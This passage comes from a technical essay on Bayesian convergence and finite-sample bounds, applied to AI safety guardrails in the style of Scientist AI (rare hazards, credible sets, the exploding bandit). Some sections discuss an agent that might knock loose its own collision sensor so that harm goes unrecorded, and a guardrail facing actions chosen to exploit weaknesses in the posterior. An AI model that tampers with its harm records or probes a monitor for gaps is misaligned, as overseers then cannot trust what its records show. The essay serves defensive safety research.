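0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.99) ≈ 1.61 nats.

All other observations favour neither theory, so the average gain over the whole record is about 1.6 millionths of a nat per observation. The prior handicap is 900 × ln 2, or about 624 nats, so the odds become even after roughly 390 million observations.

For nearly all of that time the posterior looks settled on the rival theory, which it favours by about 10^60 to 1 after 300 million observations. The true theory's posterior probability eventually rises from 1% to 99% within about six visits to the context, which span less than 2% of the record. By then the record contains nearly 200 harms that each had a probability of 1% under the rival theory.

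The cautious rule of 2024 helps only slightly. The true hypothesis assigns harm a probability fifty times higher than its rival does, so the rule switches to the true hypothesis once its posterior reaches one fiftieth of the rival's. A factor of fifty is 3.9 nats of evidence, so the block comes only two or three visits earlier, out of about 390.

An engineer who kept a tally of outcomes in this one context would notice the problem much earlier. Five harms in the first ten visits would have a probability of about 2 in 100 million under the rival. The prior therefore causes the long delay, and a class as rich as all computer programs would probably contain shorter theories that roughly identify the dangerous context. If such a theory were 100 bits longer than the rival, its posterior weight would match the rival's after about 43 visits. Those visits would still take 43 million observations,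 and the engineer would need to know which context to watch.

The number of observations required is inversely proportional to how often the context occurs. If it occurs once in a billion observations, the 900-bit true hypothesis requires about 390 billion. If it never occurs in the data, the divergence is zero, the odds stay at their prior value, and no amount of data is enough.

In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues compare a theory of actual harm with a theory of recorded harm. If the recording fails, the data begin to follow the theory about records, so the odds of the true theory fall on average, "perhaps dramatically", and more data make the posterior worse. They also acknowledge that some simple theories may fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and wrongly class harmless actions as harmful. Those errors reduce usefulness, but the mathematics also allows a simple theory to class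 harmful actions as harmless.

### One dataset, many infinite sequences

Whether the dangerous context "never occurs" depends on how the developer imagines the data continuing. The wet floor and the broken light might never coincide if the robot's logs continued forever in the same warehouse, but they would if the logs came from every warehouse in the world. Both continuations begin with the same n observations, but the posterior has a different limit in each.

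The statistics blog Not Stats Chat (2023) discusses a similar choice in a narrower problem, where an analyst has a main sample of size m and a validation sample of size n. Theorems for this problem often assume that m/n converges to a constant. An actual analysis has only one m and one n, so the assumption is about which infinite sequence the analyst chooses to place them in. The post raises the question of whether it would matter if the ratio were 2 on some days and 0.5 on others.

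Geyer asks how data on the school districts of Minnesota could go to infinity when the state has a limited number of them. A general world model raises the same question, because much of its data would consist of the existing record of human writing and measurement. Developers can add to that record, but the additions won't be independent draws from the distribution that produced the original.

### Contraction rates

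A more informative kind of theorem describes how fast the posterior approaches the truth. *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions* (Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart, 2000) gives the standard version. A sequence ε_n that shrinks to zero is a contraction rate if, for some constant M, the posterior probability of all distributions further than M·ε_n from the truth goes to zero as n grows. The distance can be total variation, which adds up the absolute differences between two densities, or the Hellinger distance, which compares their square roots.

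Their theorem has two main conditions. The model must be small enough that at most e^(nε_n²) distributions in it can all be at least ε_n apart. The prior must also give a probability of at least e^(−Cnε_n²), for some constant C, to the set of distributions very close to the truth, with closeness measured mainly by KL divergence.

The prior condition generalises the handicap in the robot example. The 900-bit truth has a weight of about e^−624 relative to its rival, so nε_n² must reach about 624 if C is 1. To tell the two theories apart, ε_n² must fall to the divergence between them, 1.6 millionths, so we again need 390 million observations.

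A developer cannot check the condition directly, because it concerns how much weight the prior puts near the unknown truth. Ghosal and colleagues explain that the prior should be spread roughly evenly over the model. They add that truly uniform priors do not exist in infinite-dimensional models, and that one should expect the condition to fail for some truths when the prior is uneven. *Rates of contraction of posterior distributions based on Gaussian process priors* (2008) reaches a similar result for Gaussian processes, a common family of probability distributions over functions, where the rate also depends on where the truth lies relative to the prior.

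For a safety case, the choice of distance matters as much as the convergence rate. Total variation and Hellinger distance both compare whole distributions of observations, so they weight contexts by how often they occur. In the robot example, the total variation distance between the truth and the rival is about one millionth. A theorem that brought the posterior to within a thousandth of the truth would still allow it to put all its weight on the rival, which underestimates the risk in the dangerous context by a factor of fifty.

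### What smoothness and dimension cost

The best-known rates are for estimating an unknown function of d inputs, such as the probability of harm as a function of a hundred sensor readings. *Adaptive Resolution for Finite-Rank Gaussian Processes* (2025) gives the minimax rate as n^(−β/(2β+d)), where β is the function's smoothness, roughly the number of derivatives it has. Minimax means that no method can guarantee a faster rate for every function of that smoothness.

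A developer needs 2^((2β+d)/β) times as much data to halve the error. With β = 1, that is 8 times as much for one input and 4,096 times as much for ten. For a hundred inputs the factor is 2^102, or about 5 × 10^30. If the function is extremely smooth, with β = 50, the factor for a hundred inputs is only 16, but the developer has to know that the function is that smooth.

The prior also has to suit the function. *Lower bounds for posterior rates with Gaussian process priors* (2008) describes a case with one input in which the posterior reaches the best rate only if the function's smoothness, β, is exactly 1/2. *Adaptive Resolution* reduces this sensitivity by placing a prior on the model's resolution, so that the data help to choose it. An adaptive method can do well when β is unknown, but its user still doesn't know which rate applies.

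One reply is that real problems are far simpler than the worst case. Neural networks learn from images with millions of pixels, which would be infeasible at the worst-case rate, so real data must have a lot of structure. Perhaps harm depends on only a few combinations of the hundred readings. *Contraction rates and projection subspace estimation with Gaussian process priors* (2024) studies this case and obtains a rate determined by the number of relevant combinations, d₀. With d₀ = 2 and β = 1, halving the error takes about 16 times more data instead of 2^102 times, ignoring logarithmic factors.

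The result requires a limit on how fast the total number of inputs grows with n. For d₀ = 2 and β = 1, the limit is a constant times √(n ln n), and the theorem requires the constant to be small but doesn't give its value. If the constant is 0.1, a hundred inputs require about 88,000 observations, and if it is 0.01, they require more than six million.

The low-dimensional structure is also an assumption about the unknown truth. To verify it, an engineer would have to vary the readings in the other 98 directions and find that the risk never changed. Spot checks can support the assumption for ordinary conditions, but any practical number of them would miss a dependence that appears in only one context in a million. The 900-bit truth differs from the simpler alternative in this way. Success on images is therefore good evidence that average error falls quickly, but much weaker evidence about rare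 hazards.

### A specimen from 2026

Consistency theorems for neural networks that treat their weights in a Bayesian way have become fairly common. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Bayesian Deep Functional Learning with Structured Region Selection*, prove one for a network that predicts a number from a curve and identifies which part of the curve matters. One of their applications predicts the duration of a phase of the heartbeat from an electrocardiogram. Their contraction theorem assumes the following:

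- The number depends on a single weighted average of the curve, transformed by a smooth function, plus normally distributed noise. The curves are independent of one another and have bounded size.
- The weights vary smoothly along the curve. They differ from zero on a finite number of intervals, and nearly everywhere on those intervals the signal is strong enough to detect.
- The scales of the prior change with the sample size in prescribed ways.
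- The network has bounded width, and its depth grows at a rate set by how smooth the true weights are and how many of them are non-zero. Choosing the right depth therefore requires facts about the truth.

Another theorem, about finding the relevant part of the curve, also assumes that any model whose predictions are close to the true model's has the same structure as the true model. Zhu and colleagues say this assumption becomes harder to verify when neighbouring parts of the curve are strongly correlated, as they often are in an electrocardiogram.

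For n observations, the contraction theorem bounds by 2e^(−cnε_n²) the probability that the posterior puts more than 2e^(−cnε_n²) of its weight further than 4ε_n from the truth. But the theorem alone doesn't give this bound a numerical value, because it specifies c only as some positive constant and the rate ε_n only up to a constant factor. If ε_n² is about (ln n / n)^(2/3), for example, then nε_n² is about 95 at 10,000 observations. With c equal to 1, the bound is practically zero. With c equal to 0.01, it is 0.78, and the theorem allows a posterior that, on most datasets of that size, puts most of its weight further than 4ε_n from the truth.

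In the limit, the method selects exactly the relevant region. On real electrocardiograms, it selected the whole clinically defined interval, but more than half of its selection lay outside it. Zhu and colleagues reasonably point out that the reference interval is a simplified stand-in and that informative parts of the signal may extend beyond it. Their method also had the lowest prediction error of the six they compared on that task. This is useful evidence, but it comes from the tests rather than the theorem. The theorem also concerns the exact posterior, while the software finds only a single peak of it, which may be local.

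Other theorems of this kind give no rate. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) prove in *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* that the posterior of their network is consistent if, among other conditions, the inputs have a density above zero throughout their range. Every region then eventually receives data, however rarely. They conclude that the method is "theoretically sound since it achieves the posterior consistency", but by that standard Geyer's estimator would also be sound.

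### Rates under extra assumptions

Bengio and colleagues (2024) give no rate of convergence in Proposition 3.1, but they write that guarantees "can be obtained under specific assumptions on the prior and the set of theories". In their example, the central limit theorem gives a rate if the changes in the log posterior odds per observation have variances with a common finite upper bound.

This works in the rare-hazard example. The true model's posterior probability catches up with its rival's after about 390 million observations, with a standard deviation of about 34 million. Two developers who sample the same world could therefore need numbers of observations that differ by tens of millions before their posteriors favor the true model.

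The calculation requires the length of the true program, the frequency of the dangerous context and the probability of harm there, and a developer who has not yet found the hazard knows none of these. It also considers only one rival. A class that contains all programs includes rivals that differ from the truth in ever rarer contexts, so the divergence has no positive minimum and no single rate covers all of them. A developer could exclude such rivals by assuming, for example, that every relevant hazard occurs at least once in 100,000 observations. This would improve on the bare limit by giving an auditor a specific claim to examine, but the safety argument would then depend on that claim.

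A more practical defence is that asymptotic approximations are often accurate. Geyer agrees and still uses them, but as a heuristic without guarantees. He recommends checking them by simulation, in which the analyst generates artificial datasets the size of the real one from a fitted model, repeats the analysis on each and sees how well it recovers the known answer. In a genetics example with 500 individuals, this check exposed a bias that the usual approximation missed. With 2,000 individuals the bias was gone, and simulation could not improve on the approximation.

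Developers of a world model could do something similar. They could choose a theory, generate n observations from it and test whether the posterior recovers it. Each test would directly measure whether n is large enough for that theory, which no limit theorem can do. By Geyer's account, the method is reliable if the truth lies in the region that the simulations cover. Developers would learn nothing about the robot's dangerous context by simulating from the simple rival, because the posterior would recover the rival at once. They would have to think of the 900-bit theory before they could simulate from it.

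The statistician Klaassen argues that, because data always come in finite amounts, the core business of his field "should be finite sample statistics". He attributes the dominance of limit theorems to the mathematical difficulty of finite-sample problems. Le Cam shared this aim and tried to state his results so that they could become approximations with explicit errors, but he reported that the bounds he could get were too often "too crude and cumbersome to be of any practical use".

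## The case for bounds that hold at every sample size

Some guarantees about Bayesian updating hold at every sample size, and the one most useful for a guardrail takes only a few lines of algebra to prove. Bengio and colleagues present it directly after their convergence result in the 2024 paper. It gives a lower bound on the true theory's posterior probability that holds from the first observation onwards, with an error probability that the developer chooses. It doesn't guarantee that the posterior will converge to the true theory.

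The result also does not require i.i.d. data. A theory here is a probability distribution over whole sequences of observations, so each observation may depend on everything before it, including the system's own earlier actions. The class of theories must still be countable, and the prior must give the true theory nonzero weight.

### A floor under the true theory

Suppose the high-risk theory is true and the warehouse robot's engineers start with a posterior probability of 0.5 for it, so the inverse is 2. A harmless run, which has probability 0.6, lowers the posterior to 0.4 and raises the inverse to 2.5. A collision, which has probability 0.4, raises the posterior to 0.8 and lowers the inverse to 1.25. The expected inverse after the run is 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 1.25 = 2, the same as before the run.

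Lemma 4.1 of the paper generalises this. Let w be the true theory's current posterior probability, p*(z) the probability it gives to the next observation z, and m(z) the posterior predictive probability of z. Bayes' rule multiplies w by p*(z)/m(z), so the inverse becomes m(z) / (w · p*(z)). To find its expected value, weight each possible observation by its true probability p*(z), which cancels:

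Σ p*(z) · m(z) / (w · p*(z)) = (1/w) · Σ m(z) ≤ 1/w.

The sum covers only the observations possible under the true theory, so its predictive probabilities add up to at most one. A quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value is called a supermartingale.

Doob's proof used a similar idea but took the expectation under the statistician's own predictions, so it required the truth to be a random draw from the prior. Lemma 4.1 takes the expectation under the true theory, whichever one that is.

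An inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 extends the lemma to all sample sizes at once. Suppose a gambler enters a casino with one dollar, never borrows, and plays only games that give her no advantage. She plans to leave as soon as she has 20 dollars. If her chance of ever getting there were more than one in twenty, she would end up with more than a dollar on average, which is impossible in such games. Her chance is therefore at most one in twenty, however long she plays and however she bets. In general, a non-negative supermartingale has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value.

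Bengio and colleagues replace the casino with a stock whose price is the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability. The price starts at one over the theory's prior probability, and by Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. This is equivalent to Proposition 4.2, that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior.

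With δ = 0.05 and a prior of 0.5, the floor for the posterior of the robot's high-risk theory is 0.025. Ten harmless runs in a row would push the posterior below that floor, but they have a probability of only 0.6% if the theory is true. If it is true, the probability that the posterior ever falls below the floor, over an unlimited number of runs, is at most 5%. Because this guarantee is time-uniform, the engineers can check the posterior after every run and stop whenever they like without weakening it.

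No general argument can raise the floor much. Bengio and colleagues show this with two theories about a sequence of zeros and ones. The true theory gives the first digit a 5% chance of being a one, while the rival gives it a 100% chance, and both treat every later digit as a fair coin toss. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.01. If the first digit is a one, its posterior drops to about 0.0005, almost exactly 5% of its prior. It stays there because both theories predict the later digits equally well. Without the i.i.d. assumption, the posterior may never converge to the truth, even when the truth has positive prior weight.

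### From the floor to a bound on harm

The simplest use of the floor is Proposition 4.3. Let h(τ) be the probability of harm that theory τ assigns to a proposed action, P(τ) its prior and P(τ | D) its posterior given the data D. While the floor holds,

h(τ*) ≤ max over τ of P(τ | D) · h(τ) / (δ · P(τ*)).

The maximum includes the true theory, whose term is at least h(τ*) because its posterior is at least δ · P(τ*). But the division makes the bound very loose. After three harmless runs, the robot's largest product is 0.091, and dividing it by 0.025 gives 3.6, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1.

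Propositions 4.4 and 4.5 avoid the division by working with a set of credible theories. The developer picks a cutoff α and ranks the theories by posterior probability. A theory belongs to the set if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. If α is below δ · P(τ*), the true theory's posterior exceeds α while the floor holds. The combined posterior can't exceed one, so the true theory is then in the set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains the true theory at every sample size, and the highest harm probability that any theory in the set assigns to an action is then an upper bound on the true one.

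Suppose the robot's engineers set α at 0.024, just under the limit. After three harmless runs, both theories are still in the set and the highest harm probability is 0.4, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.2 blocks the shortcut, which averaging over the posterior allowed at this point. Ten harmless supervised runs in a row would remove the high-risk theory from the set, and the guardrail would then allow the shortcut. Each collision along the way would require three or four more runs. If the high-risk theory is true, the probability that the guardrail ever allows the shortcut is below 5%.

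The bound can fail only if one random event occurs, in which the true theory's posterior falls below the floor. The guarantee therefore covers all actions in all contexts at once, including actions that an agent chooses after studying the posterior for weaknesses. It can also protect against rare hazards sooner. In the example where the dangerous context makes up one observation in a million, the posterior needed about 390 million observations to catch up with the truth. With a small enough α, the set includes the true theory from the start, so the guardrail blocks the action immediately.

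### Where the method comes from

The idea of acting on the worst case among credible theories predates the 2024 paper. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealised agent that collects the most probable world models until they cover a fixed share of its posterior, such as 95%. The agent then follows the policy with the best worst-case reward over that set, and sometimes hands the decision to a mentor. For a suitable class of models, a designer can choose the share so that, with arbitrarily high probability, the agent never causes a given kind of event for the first time. The designer doesn't need to specify the event in advance. The probability of asking the mentor also goes to zero, but that part of the result is asymptotic.

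The ranked set with the cutoff α comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), and Proposition 4.4 is a variant of one of that paper's theorems. The paper's system learns to imitate a human demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any credible theory of the demonstrator assigns to it. When the theories disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks the demonstrator to act.

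They tested it on an invented travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. There are about half a million theories of her behaviour, and the cutoff was 10^−14, which is about eight orders of magnitude below the true theory's prior weight if all the theories start out equally likely. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the system asked for help about 487 times per run on average, or for roughly 4% of the clients' requests, and no client ever quit. Such a small cutoff was practical here because the same clients kept returning, so wrong theories were soon ruled out, and because when theories disagreed the system asked a question, whereas a guardrail would have blocked the action. A general world model has neither advantage by default.

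### The price of a small prior weight

The guarantee requires a smaller α when the true theory has less prior weight. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. A theory then leaves the set once the evidence cuts its posterior to about a twentieth of its starting value, which is a reasonable standard of proof.

Suppose the prior is the length-based one from the Scientist AI proposal and the true theory is a 1,000-bit program (125 characters). The theory's prior weight is about 2^−1000, so with δ = 0.01 the cutoff must be below about 10^−303, and the set includes nearly any theory.

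Suppose a rival theory matches the true one except on one untested action, which it predicts will certainly cause harm. If the exception adds 400 bits to the theory's length, the rival's posterior is 2^−400 (about 10^−120) times the true theory's. This is far above the cutoff, and no data will lower it while the action remains untested. Once the true theory has most of the posterior, exceptions of up to about 1,000 bits stay in the set. The guardrail would therefore block almost any untested action describable in 125 characters, and nearly everything a general-purpose AI does is untested in some respect. A true theory one megabyte long would put the cutoff near 10^−2,400,000 and keep exceptions up to a megabyte long in the set.

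A small error probability is much less demanding. Cutting δ from 0.01 to one in a billion lowers the cutoff by a factor of ten million, which admits exceptions only 23 bits longer. A developer who can obtain the guarantee at all can therefore obtain it with very high confidence.

Choosing α is also difficult because it must be below δ times the prior weight of the true theory, which nobody has identified. Cohen and colleagues recommend a value a few orders of magnitude below that weight and accept that designers will have to estimate the weight. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, avoid the estimate by comparing each theory's posterior with its own prior. A theory stays in the set if its posterior is at least δ times its prior. By the same supermartingale argument, the true theory passes this test at all sample sizes with probability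 at least 1 − δ, whatever its prior weight.

In *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing*, Kirschner, Krause and colleagues (2025) place this test within a general method for turning a Bayesian model into a confidence sequence, a series of sets that, with a stated probability 1 − δ, all contain the truth. This gives an auditor the kind of guarantee at every sample size that the Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives only for large samples. The prior still affects the size of the sets, and the developer must fix the prior before seeing the data. Kirschner and colleagues also warn against reading a set as an ordinary credible region, because its posterior probability typically differs from 1 − δ.

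The comparison with the prior quickly removes simple theories that the data have refuted. With δ = 0.01, a theory with a prior of 0.5 leaves the set when its posterior falls below 0.005, whereas under the other test it could stay until its posterior fell to about 10^−303. But a theory with an untested exception fits the data as well as the truth does, so its ratio of posterior to prior is the same as the truth's, and it passes whenever the truth does, however long the exception is. A developer could require theories to pass both tests without adding any risk of excluding the truth, because both tests rely on the same floor. Theories with short untested exceptions would still pass.

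A sharper inequality wouldn't remove these exceptions, since no data so far count against them. A developer would have to exclude them from the class or give them much less prior weight. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues requires, among other things, that future events share their causal mechanisms with past ones. This would exclude theories in which the laws of nature change tomorrow, but it would still allow an exception that depends on an unusual context, such as a broken light.

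### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues also test the new guardrail on the exploding bandit in their 2024 paper. Each action has ten known yes-or-no features. The hidden ten-bit string determines which features add to the reward, which also includes random noise. The agent favours actions with high expected rewards, which are also the most likely to cause an explosion. They designed this conflict to imitate cases where the user's goal, such as profit, competes with safety.

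The prior gives each of the 1,024 strings equal weight, so the truth is certainly among the candidates and its prior weight is known exactly. These are ideal conditions for Proposition 4.5. Each guardrail blocks an action when its estimate of the chance of an explosion exceeds a threshold, and the episode ends if it blocks all ten actions. Over 10,000 episodes, the results were as follows:

| Guardrail | Estimate of harm | Result |
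|---|---|---|
| Cheating | True probability, which a real guardrail wouldn't know | Almost no explosions at low thresholds, many at a threshold of 0.1 |
| Posterior predictive | Average over the posterior | No explosions at low thresholds, frequent ones at higher thresholds, and generally less reward than the cheating guardrail |
| Proposition 3.3 | Theory with the largest product of posterior and harm | About as conservative as Proposition 4.5 with a low α |
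| Proposition 4.5, α near 0 | Worst theory in a large set | Almost every action blocked, few explosions, little reward |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 1 | Worst theory in a small set | Few actions blocked, frequent explosions, more reward up to a point |

With a threshold of 0.1 and a high α, early explosions became so common that the reward began to fall again. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed much like the posterior predictive guardrail and sometimes did worse on both deaths and reward.

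The cheating guardrail fails at a threshold of 0.1 despite its perfect estimates, because the threshold limits only the risk of each action. An agent that takes 25 actions with a 10% risk each has a 93% chance of at least one explosion. For a guardrail built on Proposition 4.5, the total probability of harm over k actions is at most δ plus k times the threshold. A developer who wants 1,000 actions to carry a total risk of at most 1% could set the threshold at five in a million and δ at 0.005.

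Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the worst estimate in the set was at least as high as the true probability of harm. In this test, the agent chose actions at random, and neither guardrails nor explosions interrupted it. Proposition 4.5 guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α, which is informative only if α is below about 0.001. The measured frequency was well above the guarantee at larger values of α.

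However, at large values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the harm of actions with a true harm probability of 0.5. The high overall frequency came from less dangerous actions. An auditor who saw only the overall figure would conclude that the guardrail was reliably cautious, when it was failing on the actions that mattered most. Developers who raise α to recover some usefulness should therefore report the guardrail's accuracy on dangerous actions separately.

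### Harm and recorded harm

A set of credible theories can also help when one theory predicts actual harm and another predicts recorded harm, since both fit the data equally well while the recording works. Averaging over the posterior would dilute the warning from the theory of actual harm if most of the weight were on the theory of recorded harm.

Suppose the robot could take a route that knocks its collision sensor loose. The theory about records predicts no recorded harm afterwards, so the route looks safe under that theory. The theory about actual harm predicts unrecorded collisions. If both theories are in the set, the guardrail uses the second one's estimate and blocks the route. Bengio and colleagues note that the probability that both theories stay in the set until the first failure approaches one as α approaches zero. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm,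 the system could avoid the first instance of tampering.

The protection ends if the sensor fails anyway, because the data then follow the theory about records and the lower bound for the other theory no longer applies. A broken sensor would report every run as harmless, and from even odds, ten such reports are enough to remove the high-risk theory from the robot's set, even if every run ended in a collision. The guarantee depends on the engineers protecting the sensor by other means or noticing when it breaks.

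### Open problems that affect a certificate

The last of the 2024 paper's six open problems, approximation error, affects certification most directly, because Proposition 4.5 is about the exact posterior. Suppose α is 0.00004, the exact posterior of the true theory is 0.0001, and a trained network estimates it as 0.00001. The error of 0.00009 would be negligible for most purposes, but it removes the true theory from the set, so the guarantee no longer applies. With a cutoff near 10^−303, the network would have to be accurate about probabilities too small for any sampling method to encounter.

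Kirschner and colleagues offer a partial answer. Their construction remains valid if the developer replaces the hardest part of the calculation, the average likelihood of the data over the prior, with a lower bound from variational inference, a standard approximation method. A poor approximation makes the set larger but does not reduce the guaranteed probability that it contains the truth. The developer must still calculate exactly how likely the data are under each theory, which may be impractical if a theory is a detailed program describing the world.

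The second and third problems are how to estimate the posterior efficiently and how to find the most cautious theory at run time. Bengio and colleagues suggest training networks for both tasks, but acknowledge that approximating the credible set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. If the search misses the worst theory in the set, the certificate's bound will be too low. Sampling theories can turn up a dangerous one, but it can't prove that no worse one exists.

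The fourth problem is that a full theory of the evidence may be too large to work with. Bengio and colleagues want bounds that need only partial explanations, such as a short account of how a particular action could go wrong. These bounds could also be tighter, because a short account can have far more prior weight than a complete world model. The paper doesn't yet have such a bound.

The fifth problem is turning a description of harm in ordinary language into a variable with a probability, and the choice of variable determines what the certificate is about. A set of theories could include several interpretations of the description, and the guardrail would then use the most cautious one. The remaining problem, overcaution, leaves the bound valid but can make it less useful, since a guardrail that blocks every action satisfies Proposition 4.5 trivially.

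Bengio and colleagues published the paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025. Their 2026 guardrail uses a single prediction instead of a worst case over a set of theories. To get a bound that holds at their actual sample size, developers who followed that design would have to add the credible set and accept the extra caution it brings.

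## Does the prior give the true theory any weight?

The convergence theorem and the bounds that hold at every sample size both assume that the prior gives the true theory positive weight, which a developer cannot confirm without knowing that theory. The assumption fails if she left the true theory out of the class or spread the prior over a continuous range. The posterior's behavior then depends on how much prior weight lies close to the truth and how closeness is measured.

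### Weight near the truth can be wasted

Doob's theorem allows the posterior to miss the truth on a set to which the prior gives zero probability, but another prior might give that set probability one. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, explain when this should worry a statistician. With finitely many possible outcomes, as with a coin or a die, the posterior finds the truth unless the prior excludes it. For a die, *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990) gives sharp bounds that hold for every possible sequence of throws. A prior over one collision rate is therefore unlikely to cause trouble.

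When there are infinitely many possible outcomes, a prior can give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth and the posterior can still converge to the wrong answer. Suppose an engineer records how many runs the warehouse robot makes up to and including each collision. The count can be any positive integer, and if the chance of a collision is always 1/4, the counts follow a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4. In 1963, David Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of this distribution, but when the data come from it, the posterior converges with probability one to the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. An engineer using this prior would become certain that three runs in four end in a collision, when only one in four does.

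A simpler prior with the same defect shows how this can happen. For each k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, let theory k match the truth almost exactly on counts up to k, but give all longer counts a combined probability of only e^(−10·2^k). Let its prior weight be proportional to the same tiny number, and put the remaining weight on the 3/4 theory. Theory 20 differs from the truth by about 0.3% in total variation, and later theories are closer, so every neighbourhood of the truth has some prior weight. But a count above 20 turns up about once in 315 collisions, and the first one reduces theory 20's weight to almost nothing. Theories with larger k keep their weight for longer, but they start with so little that a long count all but eliminates them before their weight can exceed that of the 3/4 theory. The posterior therefore concentrates on the 3/4 theory, even though it fits badly. With suitable numbers,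 the construction also works in reverse and leaves the engineer certain of a rate three times too low.

Diaconis and Freedman report that the usual response was that nobody would use a prior like Freedman's. They answered with a prior that a practising Bayesian had proposed for estimating the centre of a symmetric distribution of measurement errors whose shape is unknown. The shape is given a Dirichlet prior, a standard choice for unknown distributions, built around the heavy-tailed Cauchy curve. For some smooth error distributions with a main peak in the middle and a smaller one on each side, the estimate never settles, although the ordinary mean or median would converge to the right answer. If the true centre is 0, the estimate in large samples is about equally likely to lie near a wrong value γ or near −γ. The calculation behaves roughly as though the errors were Cauchy. If every error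 were exactly +2 or −2, for example, the best-fitting Cauchy curves would be centred about 1.73 to either side of the truth.

Freedman showed in 1965 that for most pairs of a prior and a truth over infinitely many outcomes, in a topological sense, the posterior fails to converge to the truth. Statisticians can avoid this problem with tail-free priors, which go through the integers one at a time and give each a share of the remaining probability. Their posteriors converge for every truth, and some tail-free prior lies arbitrarily close to any prior a statistician might start with. But Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, found that mixing a tail-free prior with extra weight on a single theory can make convergence fail again. A developer who adds her favourite theory to a well-behaved prior would run this risk.

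Priors that look neutral can fail too. In *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (1998), Diaconis and Freedman studied a response that depends in an unknown way on a list of yes-or-no features. Normal priors led to the truth whatever the dependence was, but flat priors usually did not. In their 1986 paper, they concluded that in high-dimensional problems "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have". The theorems in that paper are asymptotic, and Diaconis and Freedman offered only their opinion that the same trouble would appear in large finite samples.

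### Schwartz's condition

In 1965 Lorraine Schwartz published the standard condition that rules out such failures when the data are i.i.d. The prior must give positive probability to the theories within any given KL divergence of the truth, however small:

P{τ : KL(τ* ‖ τ) < ε} > 0 for every ε > 0.

If the prior satisfies Schwartz's condition, the posterior concentrates on every ordinary neighbourhood of the truth. Stronger convergence, such as in total variation, needs a further condition that limits the size of the class. The hand-made prior fails Schwartz's condition because theory k is roughly 10 × 1.5^k nats from the truth, which is at least 14 nats for every k. KL divergence is sensitive to events that a theory wrongly treats as almost impossible, even if they are too rare to affect total variation much.

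A prior over programs can meet the condition. Suppose the true collision rate is a real number near 0.27 that no finite program states exactly. A program that states it to ten binary places is within a millionth of a nat of the truth, and the ten extra bits reduce its prior weight by a factor of only about a thousand. The posterior can therefore converge on a truth that has no prior weight, provided that programs approximate it well in this demanding sense. A developer still cannot verify the condition for the real world, because she would have to know, among other things, that her theories do not rule out events that can happen.

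Even a posterior that converges can give the wrong uncertainty. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which lets credible intervals serve as confidence intervals, assumes a fixed number of parameters. Dennis Cox showed in 1993 that coverage can fail when the unknown is a smooth curve with a Gaussian prior. For almost every curve drawn from that prior, and for any level above zero, the true coverage of a nominal 95% region falls below that level at infinitely many sample sizes. Freedman gave further examples in 1999, using very simple models with infinitely many parameters. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a 95% credible region from a rich class of theories contains the truth 95% of the time.

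### When every theory in the class is false

If the class contains neither the truth nor good approximations to it, the posterior typically concentrates on the theory with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, sometimes called the pseudo-truth. The robot's original two theories put the collision rate at 0.1 or 0.4. If the true rate is 0.25, their divergences are about 0.092 and 0.050 nats, so the posterior concentrates on 0.4. This error happens to be cautious, because it overestimates the collision rate.

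If the prior gives the true theory no weight, the posterior can concentrate on a theory that badly underestimates harm. Suppose an action causes harm with probability 0.5 in a context that makes up 1% of the data, and never elsewhere, but every theory in the class has one constant rate of harm for all contexts. The KL-closest constant is the overall average, 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. After a million observations with 5,000 harms, the 95% credible interval runs from about 0.0049 to 0.0051, which is about 100 times too low in the only context where harm occurs.

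A guardrail that takes the worst theory in a credible set would not detect the error. The evidence against a constant rate of 0.006 is already about 10^38 to 1, so every theory left in the set puts the risk near 0.005. The model would also pass an overall calibration check, since its predicted rate of harm and the actual rate are both 0.5%. More data would only narrow the interval around 0.005. KL divergence weights each context by how often it occurs, so the pseudo-truth can summarize the data well and still be very wrong about the rare case.

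Robert Berk proved a general version of this convergence in 1966, showing that the posterior probability of any open set containing the pseudo-truth goes to one. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018), an economics paper about people who learn with a mistaken model, notes that a shrinking share of the posterior probability could still move to ever more extreme values, so averages over the posterior need not converge. This would matter for a guardrail that relied on expected losses when the losses had no upper limit.

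If two false theories are about equally close to the truth, the posterior can strongly favour one of them for no good reason. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider a class with just two rates, 0.2 and 0.8, when the true rate is 0.5. Each observation moves the log odds by two bits in one direction or the other, so the log odds follow a random walk. After 10,000 observations, the odds favour one of the rates by more than 2^50 to 1 about 80% of the time, and each rate is equally likely to be the favoured one.

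### A regression that goes wrong

The main experiments in the same paper show that Bayesian updating can miss even the pseudo-truth for a long time. Grünwald and van Ommen generated data in which an outcome Y depended on four variables, each with a coefficient of 0.1, plus noise. They then applied Bayesian updating, with standard priors, to nested linear models that used up to 50 variables, or up to 100 in a second version. All these models assume constant noise variance.

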